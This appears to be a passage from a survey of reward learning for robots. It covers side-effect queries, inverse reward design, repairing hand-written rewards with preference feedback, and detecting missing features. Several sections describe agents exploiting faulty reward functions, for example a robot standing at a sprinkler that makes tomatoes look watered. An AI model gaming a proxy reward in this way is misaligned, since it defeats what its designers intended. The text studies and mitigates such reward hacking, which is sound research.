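Question B was about a side effect, a change that the robot would make while doing something else. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, have the robot treat every such change as forbidden until the overseer allows it. This policy makes questions more valuable. A robot that goes round the box by default loses 10 each time. If it asks question B, there is a 0.95 probability that the overseer will let it push the box, which reduces its expected loss to 0.5. The question is therefore worth 9.5 instead of 4.5.

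A house contains far too many objects for a robot to ask about each one. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest path crosses a clean carpet. Other paths go through a second door, and the shorter of these require moving one of two boxes. The house also has a third box and a third door, but the robot needn't ask about them because no sensible path would touch either, whatever the overseer allowed.

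An algorithm can find the relevant objects without listing every combination of answers:

1. It plans as if everything were allowed, and notes what the best plan changes.
2. It forbids those changes in various combinations, and plans again.
3. It adds whatever the new plans change to the list, and repeats this until the list stops growing.

In the example, this leaves the carpet, two boxes and one door. These four have 16 possible combinations of forbidden changes, and the algorithm can skip the 11 that earlier plans already cover.

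Suppose the robot may interrupt the overseer only once, with a question about $k$ objects. Zhang and colleagues choose the set $\Phi$ of objects that solves

$$\min_{\Phi}\;\max_{\Phi',\,\Phi_c}\,[u(\Phi',\Phi_c) - u(\Phi,\Phi_c)]$$

where $\Phi'$ is any other set of the same size, $\Phi_c$ is the set of changes she would in fact allow, and $u$ is the value of the best plan open to the robot after her answer. In other words, the robot picks the question it would regret least in the worst case. The objects have to be considered together, since permission to move a box is useless if the door behind it must stay shut.

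In 1,500 simulated trials on a small grid with ten carpets, this method beat both a greedy rule and random questions. Its advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. The greedy rule often found the best question too when queries were very small, and almost any choice worked when they were very large.

A badly chosen question only wastes an opportunity here, because the robot still makes no change without permission. But this guarantee covers only objects on the robot's list, and it assumes that her answers are correct and that a safe plan exists from the start. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops the last assumption. If the robot can't do the task without an unapproved side effect, it asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

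In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot learn how bad side effects are instead of forbidding them all. In each round, their method first chooses which states to ask about. It groups similar states and samples more from groups where the last answers contradicted its predictions, but takes at least one state from every group. It then chooses a feedback format, such as approval, ranking, demonstration or correction, based on the expected information, the effort involved and the probability that the person will answer in that format. It gives a bonus to formats it has seldom tried.

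In four simulated tasks, the method matched or outperformed several simpler ones, including one that picked the states at random. In a navigation task where some damage to the grass was unavoidable, limiting the damage raised the average cost of reaching the goal from 36 to 49, close to the 51 of a robot that knew the true penalties.

When Anand and Saisubramanian tested the feedback formats one at a time, corrections prevented side effects with less feedback than the others, though they required someone to watch the robot constantly. INQUIRE rarely chose corrections, but it inferred much less from each one. In Anand and Saisubramanian's method, a correction tells the robot that every action except the one the person chose is unacceptable in that state. This makes a correction very informative when only one action is safe. But if an overseer steers the robot left of a vase when going right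 would have been just as good, the robot learns that going right does harm.

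## Repairing a reward function that a person has written

Usually somebody writes a reward function, trains the machine, watches what it does, changes a number and trains it again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found some version of this loop in all eight of the driving publications whose authors described how they had designed their rewards. Even a faulty hand-written reward function contains much of what its author wants, so discarding it and learning everything from questions seems wasteful. Several methods instead keep the function and look for its mistakes.

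### What trial and error misses

The loop tests a reward function only in the situations the designer watches. In the food-and-water grid world that Booth and colleagues used, 25 of the 30 practitioners wrote a reward function that worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 wrote one that also worked when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave the agent 0.5 for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for each step on which it was neither. With these rewards, walking to the food was worthwhile when it was close, but when it was far away the best policy was to stay at the water and keep drinking.

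A designer working by trial and error may also change a reward function that was fine, because the bad behaviour came from the learning algorithm or its settings. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did the real task while training on them, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. Changing the learning algorithm had similar effects, and one reward function scored about 232,000 with one algorithm and 107 with another. Of the 22 practitioners whose results could be checked, 15 had tried and abandoned a reward function that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm.

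### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to avoid grass where possible. She writes its reward function with only dirt and grass in mind. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava, which the function doesn't penalize, and drives into it. A reward function with an enormous lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour in the places Alice considered, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

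Inverse reward design turns this argument into a calculation. It assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that lead to good behaviour, judged by the intended reward, in the environments they have in mind. Writing a reward function is then another noisy-rational choice, made from all the reward functions the designer could have written:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,J_w(\pi_{\tilde w})\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\big(\beta\,J_w(\pi_{v})\big)}$$

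Here $\tilde w$ is the proxy she wrote, $w$ is a candidate for her intended reward, and $\pi_{\tilde w}$ is the robot's policy under the proxy. $J_w$ is a policy's total reward under $w$ in the training environment. The sum is over every proxy $v$ she might have written. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate.

Suppose the overseer writes the reward function for her coffee robot while thinking only of the first kitchen, where the long route takes 4 extra units of time. She writes a closeness penalty of 5. To keep the sums short, say that she could have written only 2, 5 or 10, and that her true penalty is equally likely to be any of these. The robot takes the short route if the written penalty is 2 and the long one if it is 5 or 10. With $\beta = 1$, the results are:

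| True penalty | True reward, short route | True reward, long route | Chance she writes 5 | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −12 | −14 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 5 | −15 | −14 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 10 | −20 | −14 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

She wrote a penalty of 5, but the robot now assigns a slightly higher probability to 10, because the long route succeeds more clearly if the penalty is 10. The robot would have assigned the same probabilities if she had written 10. It learns from her reward function only that the long route is a good one in that kitchen.

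Designers often choose the numbers in a reward function with little thought. One practitioner in Booth and colleagues' study settled the best and worst states, then gave another "some arbitrary small value". But a person who writes 5 may have a reason for not writing 10. If a designer chose her numbers carefully, the method discards that information and leaves more uncertainty than it needs to.

The sum in the formula is hard to compute, because the robot has to plan its behaviour under every proxy the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample some of these proxies or use a shortcut, in which the robot works out what it would do in the training environment under the written reward, then learns from this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it $\beta$ times.

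### Caution and its price

In the second kitchen, the long route takes 8 extra units of time. A robot that takes the written penalty of 5 literally chooses the short route, which is a mistake if the true penalty is 10. A robot that maximizes expected reward under the new probabilities makes the same choice, because the average penalty is about 7.1, which is less than 8. Averaging over reward functions is the same as planning with the average weights, so the robot's uncertainty affects its choice only through those averages.

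Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the trajectory with the best worst case. The short route's reward could be as low as $-20$, while the long route's is $-18$ whatever the penalty, so the robot takes the long route. This avoids a regret of 2 if the penalty is 10, but causes a regret of 3 if the penalty is 5 and of 6 if it is 2. The long route has an expected regret of about 1.9, against 1.0 for the short route, so it is a good choice only for someone who cares more about the worst case than the average.

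Worst-case planning also depends on where a feature's zero is set. Suppose the designer had measured closeness so that the short route scored 0 and the long one $-1$. The kitchen is the same, but the short route now has a reward of $-10$ for certain, and the long one could be as bad as $-16$, so the cautious robot takes the short route. To prevent this, the robot has to compare each trajectory with a reference point. The best reference in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests was the average behaviour in the training environment. In the kitchen, that is the long route the overseer had approved, and with this reference the robot again takes the long route.

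The main experiment used grid maps of dirt and grass for training and added 5% lava for testing. In one version, the robot could recognise lava but had no evidence about its penalty. In another, two sensors agreed about the terrain in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava far less often than one that followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. The method did worse when a classifier had first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could label lava as the target.

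The researchers drew the proxy reward functions in these experiments at random or set them by hand instead of having people design them, so the results don't test whether people design rewards in the way the formula assumes. Caution also becomes a bigger drawback as the number of unfamiliar things in the world grows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot that avoids lava would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They expected that the robot would have to use its uncertainty to ask the designer further questions.

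### Asking the designer to choose between reward functions

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, developed such questions. In their example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay \$5 to avoid a stopover and \$3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her first reward function counts only the price, so the assistant picks a \$6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks the \$7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks she has finished. But the assistant never wrongly picked an overnight flight in her tests, so she forgot to penalize those, and it later buys one.

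Inverse reward design alone can't recover this preference, because her final reward function shows only which flight she considers best. In the active version, she chooses which reward function she would rather use from a small set. In the example, both options ignore stops, but one leads to an \$8 daytime flight and the other to a \$6 overnight one. She wants neither flight, but choosing the \$8 one shows that she would pay to avoid flying overnight. If she never erred, a series of choices between such pairs could rank every candidate reward function, whereas a single choice from the full list reveals only the best.

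The robot picks the set with the highest information gain. It can also ask a *feature query*, in which it fixes most of the weights and lets her adjust one or a few, perhaps with sliders that show how the behaviour changes. Mindermann and colleagues give several reasons for asking about reward functions instead of trajectories. There are usually far fewer weights than possible trajectories, and a single slider covers hundreds of reward functions. The behaviour she sees is also optimal for some reward function, so it is easier to interpret than a random trajectory.

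They tested the method with a simulated designer on two problems: a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each, and a grid with 20 objects that the agent should approach or avoid. After as few as five queries, even randomly chosen small sets led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and actively chosen sets did better still. The learner could also infer a reward function with interactions between features while asking only about simple weighted sums. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was itself a weighted sum, it became confident but still had high regret in new environments, so a designer who monitored only its uncertainty would not have noticed the problem.

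The simulated designer was equally reliable no matter how many options she had to compare, which is unlikely to be true of a person. If no flight in the training set leaves overnight, her choices between reward functions can't reveal what she thinks of overnight flights, and the robot has to change the environment to find out.

### Showing the designer where the reward may fail

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot helps the designer revise her reward function by proposing new environments to test it in. She first writes a reward function for an initial set of environments. The robot uses inverse reward design to infer which intended rewards are still plausible, then searches a simulator for the environment where her next reward function should give it the most information about which of them is right. She watches what the robot does there and revises the reward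 function.

In the coffee example, the robot assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.41 and 0.49 to penalties of 2, 5 and 10. The robot would learn nothing from a kitchen where the detour lowers the reward by 15, because the short route is best under all three penalties. A kitchen where the detour lowers the reward by 8 separates the penalty of 10 from the other two. This splits the probability almost evenly, so the robot would propose that kitchen. In it, a robot using the written penalty of 5 carries the coffee over the laptop. If her true penalty is 10, she sees the mistake in simulation and raises the written penalty.

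The designer can revise her reward function so that it works in all the scenes so far, or she can write a separate one for the new scene and let the robot combine them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) compared these two approaches in grid worlds, and He and Dragan cite it as evidence that writing separate reward functions is less of a burden.

He and Dragan tested their method on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles. With simulated designers, the method led to lower regret in new scenes than choosing scenes at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy. In one, the car crashed on an almost empty road with two other cars.

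They also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew the experts' intended rewards, so the researchers counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding or leaving the road. The reward functions designed with the proposed scenes led to the fewest violations. In some of the proposed scenes, the experts rated the car's behaviour as bad even though the car had broken none of the rules. In several of these, it had narrowly missed another car.

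Searching a simulator for failures addresses a weakness of ordinary corrections, which can fix an error only after the robot has shown the bad behaviour. But the simulator has to contain the relevant scene. If none of its kitchens contains a sleeping baby, for example, the search will never propose a scene with one. He and Dragan note that the robot may still fail in unanticipated ways if it will work in environments very different from those available during development. The method is also not guaranteed to find the failures that the simulator could reveal.

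### Adding a correction to the written reward

The methods so far leave the designer to rewrite her own reward function, but others learn a correction and add it to what she wrote. In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023), a user watches the agent's best runs during training, marks stretches of unwanted behaviour and explains what is wrong with them, for example by pointing to a feature. The method generates thousands of similar stretches from each marked one, trains a network to recognise them and penalises the agent for them.

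*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, by Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Logan Mondal Bhamidipaty and Emma Brunskill, introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which needs only comparisons. The repaired reward for a move from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ is

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

where $r_{\text{proxy}}$ is the written reward and $g$ is a neural network that learns the correction. The method also needs a reference policy, such as an older controller or an imitation of a few human runs. It repeats three steps:

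1. It trains a policy on the current reward.
2. It runs this policy and the reference policy several times each, pairs every run of one with every run of the other, and asks the overseer which run in each pair she prefers.
3. It fits $g$ to all the answers so far.

Many different corrections would fit the same answers. If the written reward ranks run A above run B and the overseer prefers B, the learner can lower A or raise B. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that a written reward usually goes wrong by scoring something too high, so they minimize a loss that favours lowering A:

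$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a run $\tau$. The term $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss for learning from comparisons, and it falls as the repaired reward predicts her answers better. $D^+$ contains the pairs that the written reward already ranks as she does, and the middle term discourages correcting either run in these pairs. $D^-$ contains the other pairs, and the last term discourages correcting the run she preferred. Lowering the reward of the run she rejected therefore fits her answer with the least penalty. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as $D^+$ grows, so enough evidence can override these assumptions.

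The coffee scene shows how one answer can be enough. Suppose the written penalty is 1, the true penalty is 10, and the reference policy is an old controller that always makes the aimless 19-unit detour.

| Route | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short | −11 | −20 |
| Long | −14 | −14 |
| Aimless detour | −19 | −19 |

The robot takes the short route, and the overseer prefers the detour. If the learner raised the detour's reward above $-11$, the robot would copy the old controller and have a regret of 5. PBRR instead lowers the short route's reward below $-19$. The long route now has the highest reward, so the robot takes it, although the overseer has never seen it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a similar example to prove that one well-chosen comparison can be enough where the number of random comparisons needed grows with the number of states.

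The method can also stop too early. If the middle route is available, with a written reward of $-11.5$ and a true reward of $-16$, the robot takes it after the first repair. The overseer prefers this route to the detour, and the written reward ranks the two the same way, so the learner makes no further changes. The robot still has a regret of 2, and more comparisons with the same reference policy won't remove it.

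### The tests of reward repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in four simulations, which Laidlaw and colleagues had also used in their work on reward hacking.

| Simulation | Fault in the written reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, so cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Imitates real governments' measures | 6,241 |
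| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Tomato watering | Rewards standing at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method with several others. One was Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for diverging from the reference policy. Two others learned a reward function from scratch, one with such a penalty and one without. The most similar methods were *residual reward models*, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2025. These also add a learned correction to the written reward, but they use only the standard loss and collect preferences on pairs of runs from the current policy whose ranking is most uncertain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested them with and without the penalty.

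PBRR matched or beat every competing method in all four simulations, averaged over three training runs. After two rounds, it was already ahead of them all in every simulation except traffic, where it tied with learning from scratch. It also beat its reference policy every time. The competing methods' results often rose and fell as they received more comparisons, which would be a serious problem in practice because a designer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know when to stop.

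The tomato simulation shows why the competing methods did poorly. The residual model's robot walked to the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. The overseer preferred runs that watered more of these three, so the learner raised the reward in that part of the garden, and the robot never explored the rest. After 1,800 comparisons, the learner that started from scratch had learned to reward being on a tomato square, so its robot stayed on one square, although only the first visit waters the plant.

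Both the loss and the choice of comparisons contributed to the result. With the standard loss, PBRR learned to overvalue whatever the reference policy did. Residual models trained with PBRR's loss still needed more comparisons than PBRR in every simulation except traffic. A randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well as a good one, apparently because it visited states that the trained policy did not.

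But a noisy-rational simulation answered these questions, not a person. It compared whole runs by their true reward, which is also how the learner assumed people choose. A real overseer would have to compare two simulated pandemics of 192 steps each, and there is evidence that people judge behaviour more by its regret than by its total reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that the repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the overseer ranks runs by regret without error, that the comparisons cover every run either policy could produce, and that the number of rounds is unlimited. The experiments met none of these conditions. The guarantee is also only as strong as the reference policy, so it is weak when that policy is random. A second theorem shows that total regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds,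 but it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the method compares other policies when the usual pair is not informative enough. The experiments left out this exploration because it was too hard to compute.

The repaired rewards mostly still worked when the researchers trained new policies on them. In traffic and pandemic control, longer training gave equal or better results. In insulin dosing, training for much longer than during the repair eventually made the patient's results worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it means the insulin reward is safe only for a certain amount of optimisation. Booth and colleagues found that rewards people had tuned by hand also depended on the training method.

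### Are a few corrections enough?

The case for repair is that a written reward may be wrong about only a few transitions, and fixing these takes less feedback than learning a whole reward from scratch. The results support that comparison, but they are weaker evidence that the total effort is small. PBRR took two rounds, or 12,482 comparisons, to gain its early lead in the pandemic simulation. At half a minute each, these would take about 104 hours. An overseer could save much of this time by ranking the runs instead of judging every pair, but the study didn't test that.

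Gajcin and colleagues measured effort more directly, again with simulated users. Their method needed an average of 3 marked stretches of behaviour to stop an agent from turning on the spot, 4.34 to stop a shop from ordering stock too often, and 123.33 to stop a car from changing lanes too often. Each reward function had a single omission that takes one sentence to describe, but the car could change lanes too often in many ways, at different speeds and in different traffic. The number of corrections therefore seems to depend less on how many mistakes the designer made than on how many forms the resulting behaviour can take and how well the learner generalizes from one form to another.

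The benchmarks also favour repair because researchers chose written rewards that each had a known fault that optimisation exploits but were otherwise mostly sound. A reward function with many small errors in its weights might need corrections almost everywhere, so starting from the written version would save little effort.

### What optimised behaviour exposes

Training a policy on a reward function can reveal much of what its designer would otherwise have to guess about where it is wrong, since optimisation tends to find overvalued behaviour. If she rejects that behaviour and the learner lowers its reward, the next policy adopts whichever behaviour is now rewarded most. Repeated rounds can remove overvalued behaviours one by one, as long as the training is strong enough to find them. The insulin result suggests that some remained which only longer training would have found.

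Undervalued behaviour doesn't show up this way. In the kitchen where the detour reduces the reward by 15, the robot takes the long route because the written penalty for the short one is 50. The true penalty is 10, so the robot's regret is 5. If the reference policy also takes the long route, the overseer compares two identical runs and the error remains. She can reveal it only if the reference policy happens to take the short route.

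Even then, PBRR corrects the wrong route's reward because it favours lowering rewards over raising them. The written reward correctly gives the long route $-25$, but it gives the short route $-60$ when it should give $-20$. PBRR tends to lower the long route's reward below $-60$, which produces the right behaviour in this kitchen but gives a harmless stretch of floor a very low reward. If the correction carries over to other errands that cross the same floor, the robot will avoid it there too. In a version of the tomato simulation where the written reward wrongly penalized three of the nine tomatoes, PBRR still came close to the best possible result, but it needed more comparisons than before.

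By contrast, an overseer giving corrections can push the robot onto the short route even if neither policy has ever taken it, as long as she thinks of that route and can see that it would be better.

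## Features the machine lacks or the teacher neglected

When the overseer pushes the coffee robot away from the laptop, the robot can learn about laptops from the push only if closeness to the laptop is one of its features. If that feature is missing and the robot measures only time, it can register only that she moved it onto a slower route.

A robot that does measure how close the coffee is to the laptop can still learn the wrong reward. The overseer may have paid so little attention to the laptop in her demonstrations that the robot can learn almost nothing about it from them, which leaves the feature *underspecified*. The robot may also *confuse* two features that vary together. If a second cup stands next to the laptop every time she teaches, keeping the coffee away from the laptop also keeps it away from the cup, and the robot may learn to avoid the cup instead.

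All three faults can lead a robot to carry coffee over a keyboard, but they need different remedies. A robot can work out on its own that it should ask about an underspecified feature, but not about a missing one.

### Why a robot can't aim a question at a missing feature

With a weight of $-1$ on time and $\beta = 1$, the time-only robot scores the short route at $-10$ and the long one at $-14$, so it assigns a probability of only $1/(1+e^{4}) \approx 0.018$ to the overseer choosing the long one. She chooses it because of the laptop, but the robot can attribute her choice only to carelessness or a liking for delay.

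Suppose the robot had assigned a probability of 0.01 to the hypothesis that she likes delay, with a weight of $+1$ on time. Her choice is about 55 times as likely under that hypothesis, so one answer raises its probability to 0.36 and a second raises it to 0.97. The robot will then take the aimless detour of 19 units whenever it can, with a regret of 5. This is an example of *hypothesis-space misspecification*, in which none of the reward functions the robot can consider is close to the intended one. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses the robot already has, so more answers can make it more certain of a wrong one.

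Could a better question have prevented this? The most useful one would compare two routes that both take 14 units, one over the laptop and one clear of it. But every weight on time gives these routes equal scores, so every hypothesis the robot has predicts each answer with a probability of 1/2. Knowing the weights would not help the robot predict her answer, so the information gain is zero. The same holds for any query $Q$ where

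$$P(q\mid Q,w) = P(q\mid Q)\quad\text{for every } w$$

because no answer $q$ can then favour one hypothesis over another. Rules that count regret also score the question at zero, since no answer would change the robot's plan. Volume removal would favour it, but only for the same reason that it favours two identical routes. Merker and colleagues note a version of this in their own method: if two trajectories agree on all the features that count in the robot's model of the answer, the query yields no information.

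By this argument, the robot can't deliberately choose a question that involves the laptop, but it may ask one by chance. If one random question in twenty involves the laptop, the probability that at least one of twenty questions does is 0.64. For a feature that comes up in one question in a thousand, the probability is 0.02. Random questions therefore tend to miss rare features, much as corrections do.

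The robot also has to detect that the answer was odd. One way would be to show her the same two 14-unit routes ten times, swapping their positions on the screen. The robot's model treats each answer as a fair coin flip, so it gives ten identical answers a probability of about 0.002. If she picks the clear route every time, she evidently sees a difference that the robot doesn't. However, someone who doesn't care might simply stick to her first answer, and the test uses half of a twenty-question budget.

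A simpler reply is that the overseer can tell the robot what it is missing. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system in which she corrects the robot in words. A language model checks whether the robot's existing features capture what she said. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. The argument doesn't apply here, because the information about what to add comes from her and not from the robot's own uncertainty. But she offers a correction only after noticing or thinking of a problem, so the system won't add a feature for a danger she hasn't considered.

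### Noticing that nothing fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a way for a robot to detect that it can't explain what a person is doing. Most methods fix her reliability $\beta$ in advance, but here the robot infers it together with the weights:

$$P(w,\beta\mid\xi)\propto P(\xi\mid w,\beta)\,P(w,\beta)$$

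where $\xi$ is what she did. If some set of weights explains her behaviour well, the robot finds a high $\beta$ for those weights. If none does, even the best weights come with a low $\beta$, because she looks as if she were acting at random. Bobu and colleagues call $\beta$ the robot's *situational confidence*. They fix the length of the weight vector so that values of $\beta$ can be compared.

Suppose the time-only robot, with its weight fixed at $-1$, initially assigns equal probability to $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$. After the overseer picks the long route, the probability of $\beta = 0$ is $0.5/(0.5+0.018) \approx 0.97$. The robot can then stop and ask what she meant, or ignore her choice and carry on.

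But if the robot can also consider that she might like delay, her choice fits well and the robot stays confident. It needs a second choice to detect the mistake. Suppose she also prefers the long route to the aimless detour. She has now picked the slower option once and the faster option once, and no weight on time makes that pair of answers more than about 25% likely. After three such pairs, even the best-fitting weight gives her answers a combined probability below 2%. Varied evidence therefore matters more than a large amount of it.

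Bobu and colleagues found in a study with 12 participants that a robot's low confidence can reveal a missing feature, but not always. Participants guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, height above the table and distance to a laptop. When participants had to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot lacked, its belief spread over all the weights with low confidence. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred from such a path, with high confidence, that the goal was to avoid the laptop. Its confidence dropped when all 12 demonstrations were combined, because others had gone straight past the laptop.

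The confidence estimate can also be low when no feature is missing. The robot's height feature added up the distance to the table at every point of the path, so the best possible demonstration was to move the cup straight down to the table and then slide it along. Most people lowered it gradually, which the robot interpreted as noise even though it already had the height feature. More generally, low confidence doesn't show whether the robot lacks a feature or has a wrong model of how the person behaves.

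For corrections, the robot needs an answer within moments, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut based on effort. If she wants the cup lower, she will probably push it straight down. If she pushes it mostly sideways and it happens to sink a little, she probably wanted something else. The estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2)}$$

where $u$ is her push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of a push and $\lambda$ is the cost of effort. A wasteful push gives a low $\hat\beta$. The robot then makes its usual weight update, but shrinks it according to the probability that the push had nothing to do with the features it knows.

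In a test with 12 more people, participants corrected a robot that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The robot sometimes lacked the feature they were correcting. When it did, the robot with the confidence estimate ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push. When the feature was present, the two did not differ significantly. People also reported less often that the robot with the confidence estimate had unlearned things it was already doing right.

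This is a real but limited gain. When the robot had no feature for holding the cup upright, it avoided learning something false, but it still didn't learn to hold the cup upright. Bobu and colleagues also warn that detection becomes harder as the hypothesis space grows, since a rich enough set of reward functions will nearly always contain one that fits a single demonstration.

### Teaching the missing feature

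In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot treats low confidence in a correction as a sign that a feature is missing and asks the overseer for *feature traces*, which don't require her to perform the task. To teach closeness to the laptop, for example, she holds the robot's arm over the laptop and draws it away until she is comfortable with the distance, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

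A neural network learns the feature from the order of the states along each trace. If state $s$ comes before $s'$, the feature should be stronger in $s$, and the network fits

$$P(s \text{ over } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}$$

where $\phi$ is the new feature. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to a feature instead of a reward. It gets a lot out of each movement. A trace of 39 states, the average in the tests, contains 741 ordered pairs. The training also encourages all traces to start at about the same value and to end at about the same value. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero and goes back to the correction it couldn't explain, which now tells it what the weight should be.

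This method, tested on a real robot arm with traces from an expert, learned more accurate rewards in three tasks than a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations, regardless of the number of traces or demonstrations. Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, giving ten traces for each. Their features were much better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than the expert's. Rewards built from their features still outperformed the network trained on expert demonstrations from the physical robot.

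But the experimenters told these people which feature to teach. Someone who pushes a robot away may know that she disliked what it did without knowing which measurable quantity caused the problem, and Bobu and colleagues mention comfort as something people might not know how to teach. All 12 participants also had a technical background. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* also reports that the network had trouble learning from positions and orientations together because of accidental correlations between them. The researchers therefore trained each feature on only one of the two, which gave the robot some help in finding the relevant inputs.

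*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that teaching can start without waiting for a correction. The person first teaches each feature separately with traces, then demonstrates how to combine them. This avoids an initial accident, but she must list in advance everything she cares about, which is much of what makes rewards hard to write.

A trace over a cluttered table can also be ambiguous. When the overseer drags the arm away from the laptop, she also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose that she move the laptop instead of the arm. She rearranges objects in a virtual copy of the scene, where the robot repeats the same motion, until she finds the motion acceptable. Because the motion stays the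 same, only the object she moved can explain her edit.

A teacher can edit the scene to express preferences that she can't express by pushing the robot's arm. If she wants a cup kept away from the laptop while both are on the table, pushing the arm doesn't change the distance between them. She can also swap an open cup for a closed one to show that only an open cup is a danger.

In the most telling test, a cup stood next to the laptop, but only the laptop mattered. When the traces moved the robot, all the learning methods learned to avoid both objects. When the traces moved the laptop, one method learned to avoid the laptop alone. That method's network received each object's type, properties such as "open" or "fragile", and position relative to the robot's hand. Networks that had to infer these relations avoided too wide an area, and the original feature-learning method failed. The right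 kind of correction was therefore necessary here but not sufficient. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and do not yet know whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop when the robot's behavior bothers them.

### When the overseer's attention was elsewhere

Someone who demonstrates how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and let its distance from the laptop vary. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving each feature its own reliability:

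$$P(\xi\mid w,\beta)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,w_i\,\Phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is how much attention she pays to feature $i$. The demonstrations depend only on the product $\beta_i w_i$. If she ignores the laptop, $\beta_i$ is 0, and a penalty of 10 leads to the same demonstrations as no penalty. A standard learner sets her attention to full, so it estimates the penalty as 0.

Unlike the time-only robot, this one has hypotheses that differ about the laptop, so it can gain information by asking, but it first has to discover that it should ask about the laptop. Merker and colleagues start from the observation that people keep a feature steady when they attend to it. Suppose closeness to the laptop in five demonstrations is 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 1.0 and 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.175. If the values are instead 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.05, the variance is 0.0025, and the teacher was probably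 keeping her distance on purpose.

What counts as a high variance differs from feature to feature. The researchers therefore simulate demonstrators who attend to different sets of features, and record how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they don't. The robot can then compute the probability of any set $U$ of neglected features:

$$P(U\mid\sigma^2)\propto P(U)\prod_i P(\sigma_i^2\mid o_i)$$

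where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$, and $o_i$ is 0 if the feature is in $U$ and 1 otherwise. A language model first removes features that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. These also vary a lot, and asking about them would waste the overseer's time.

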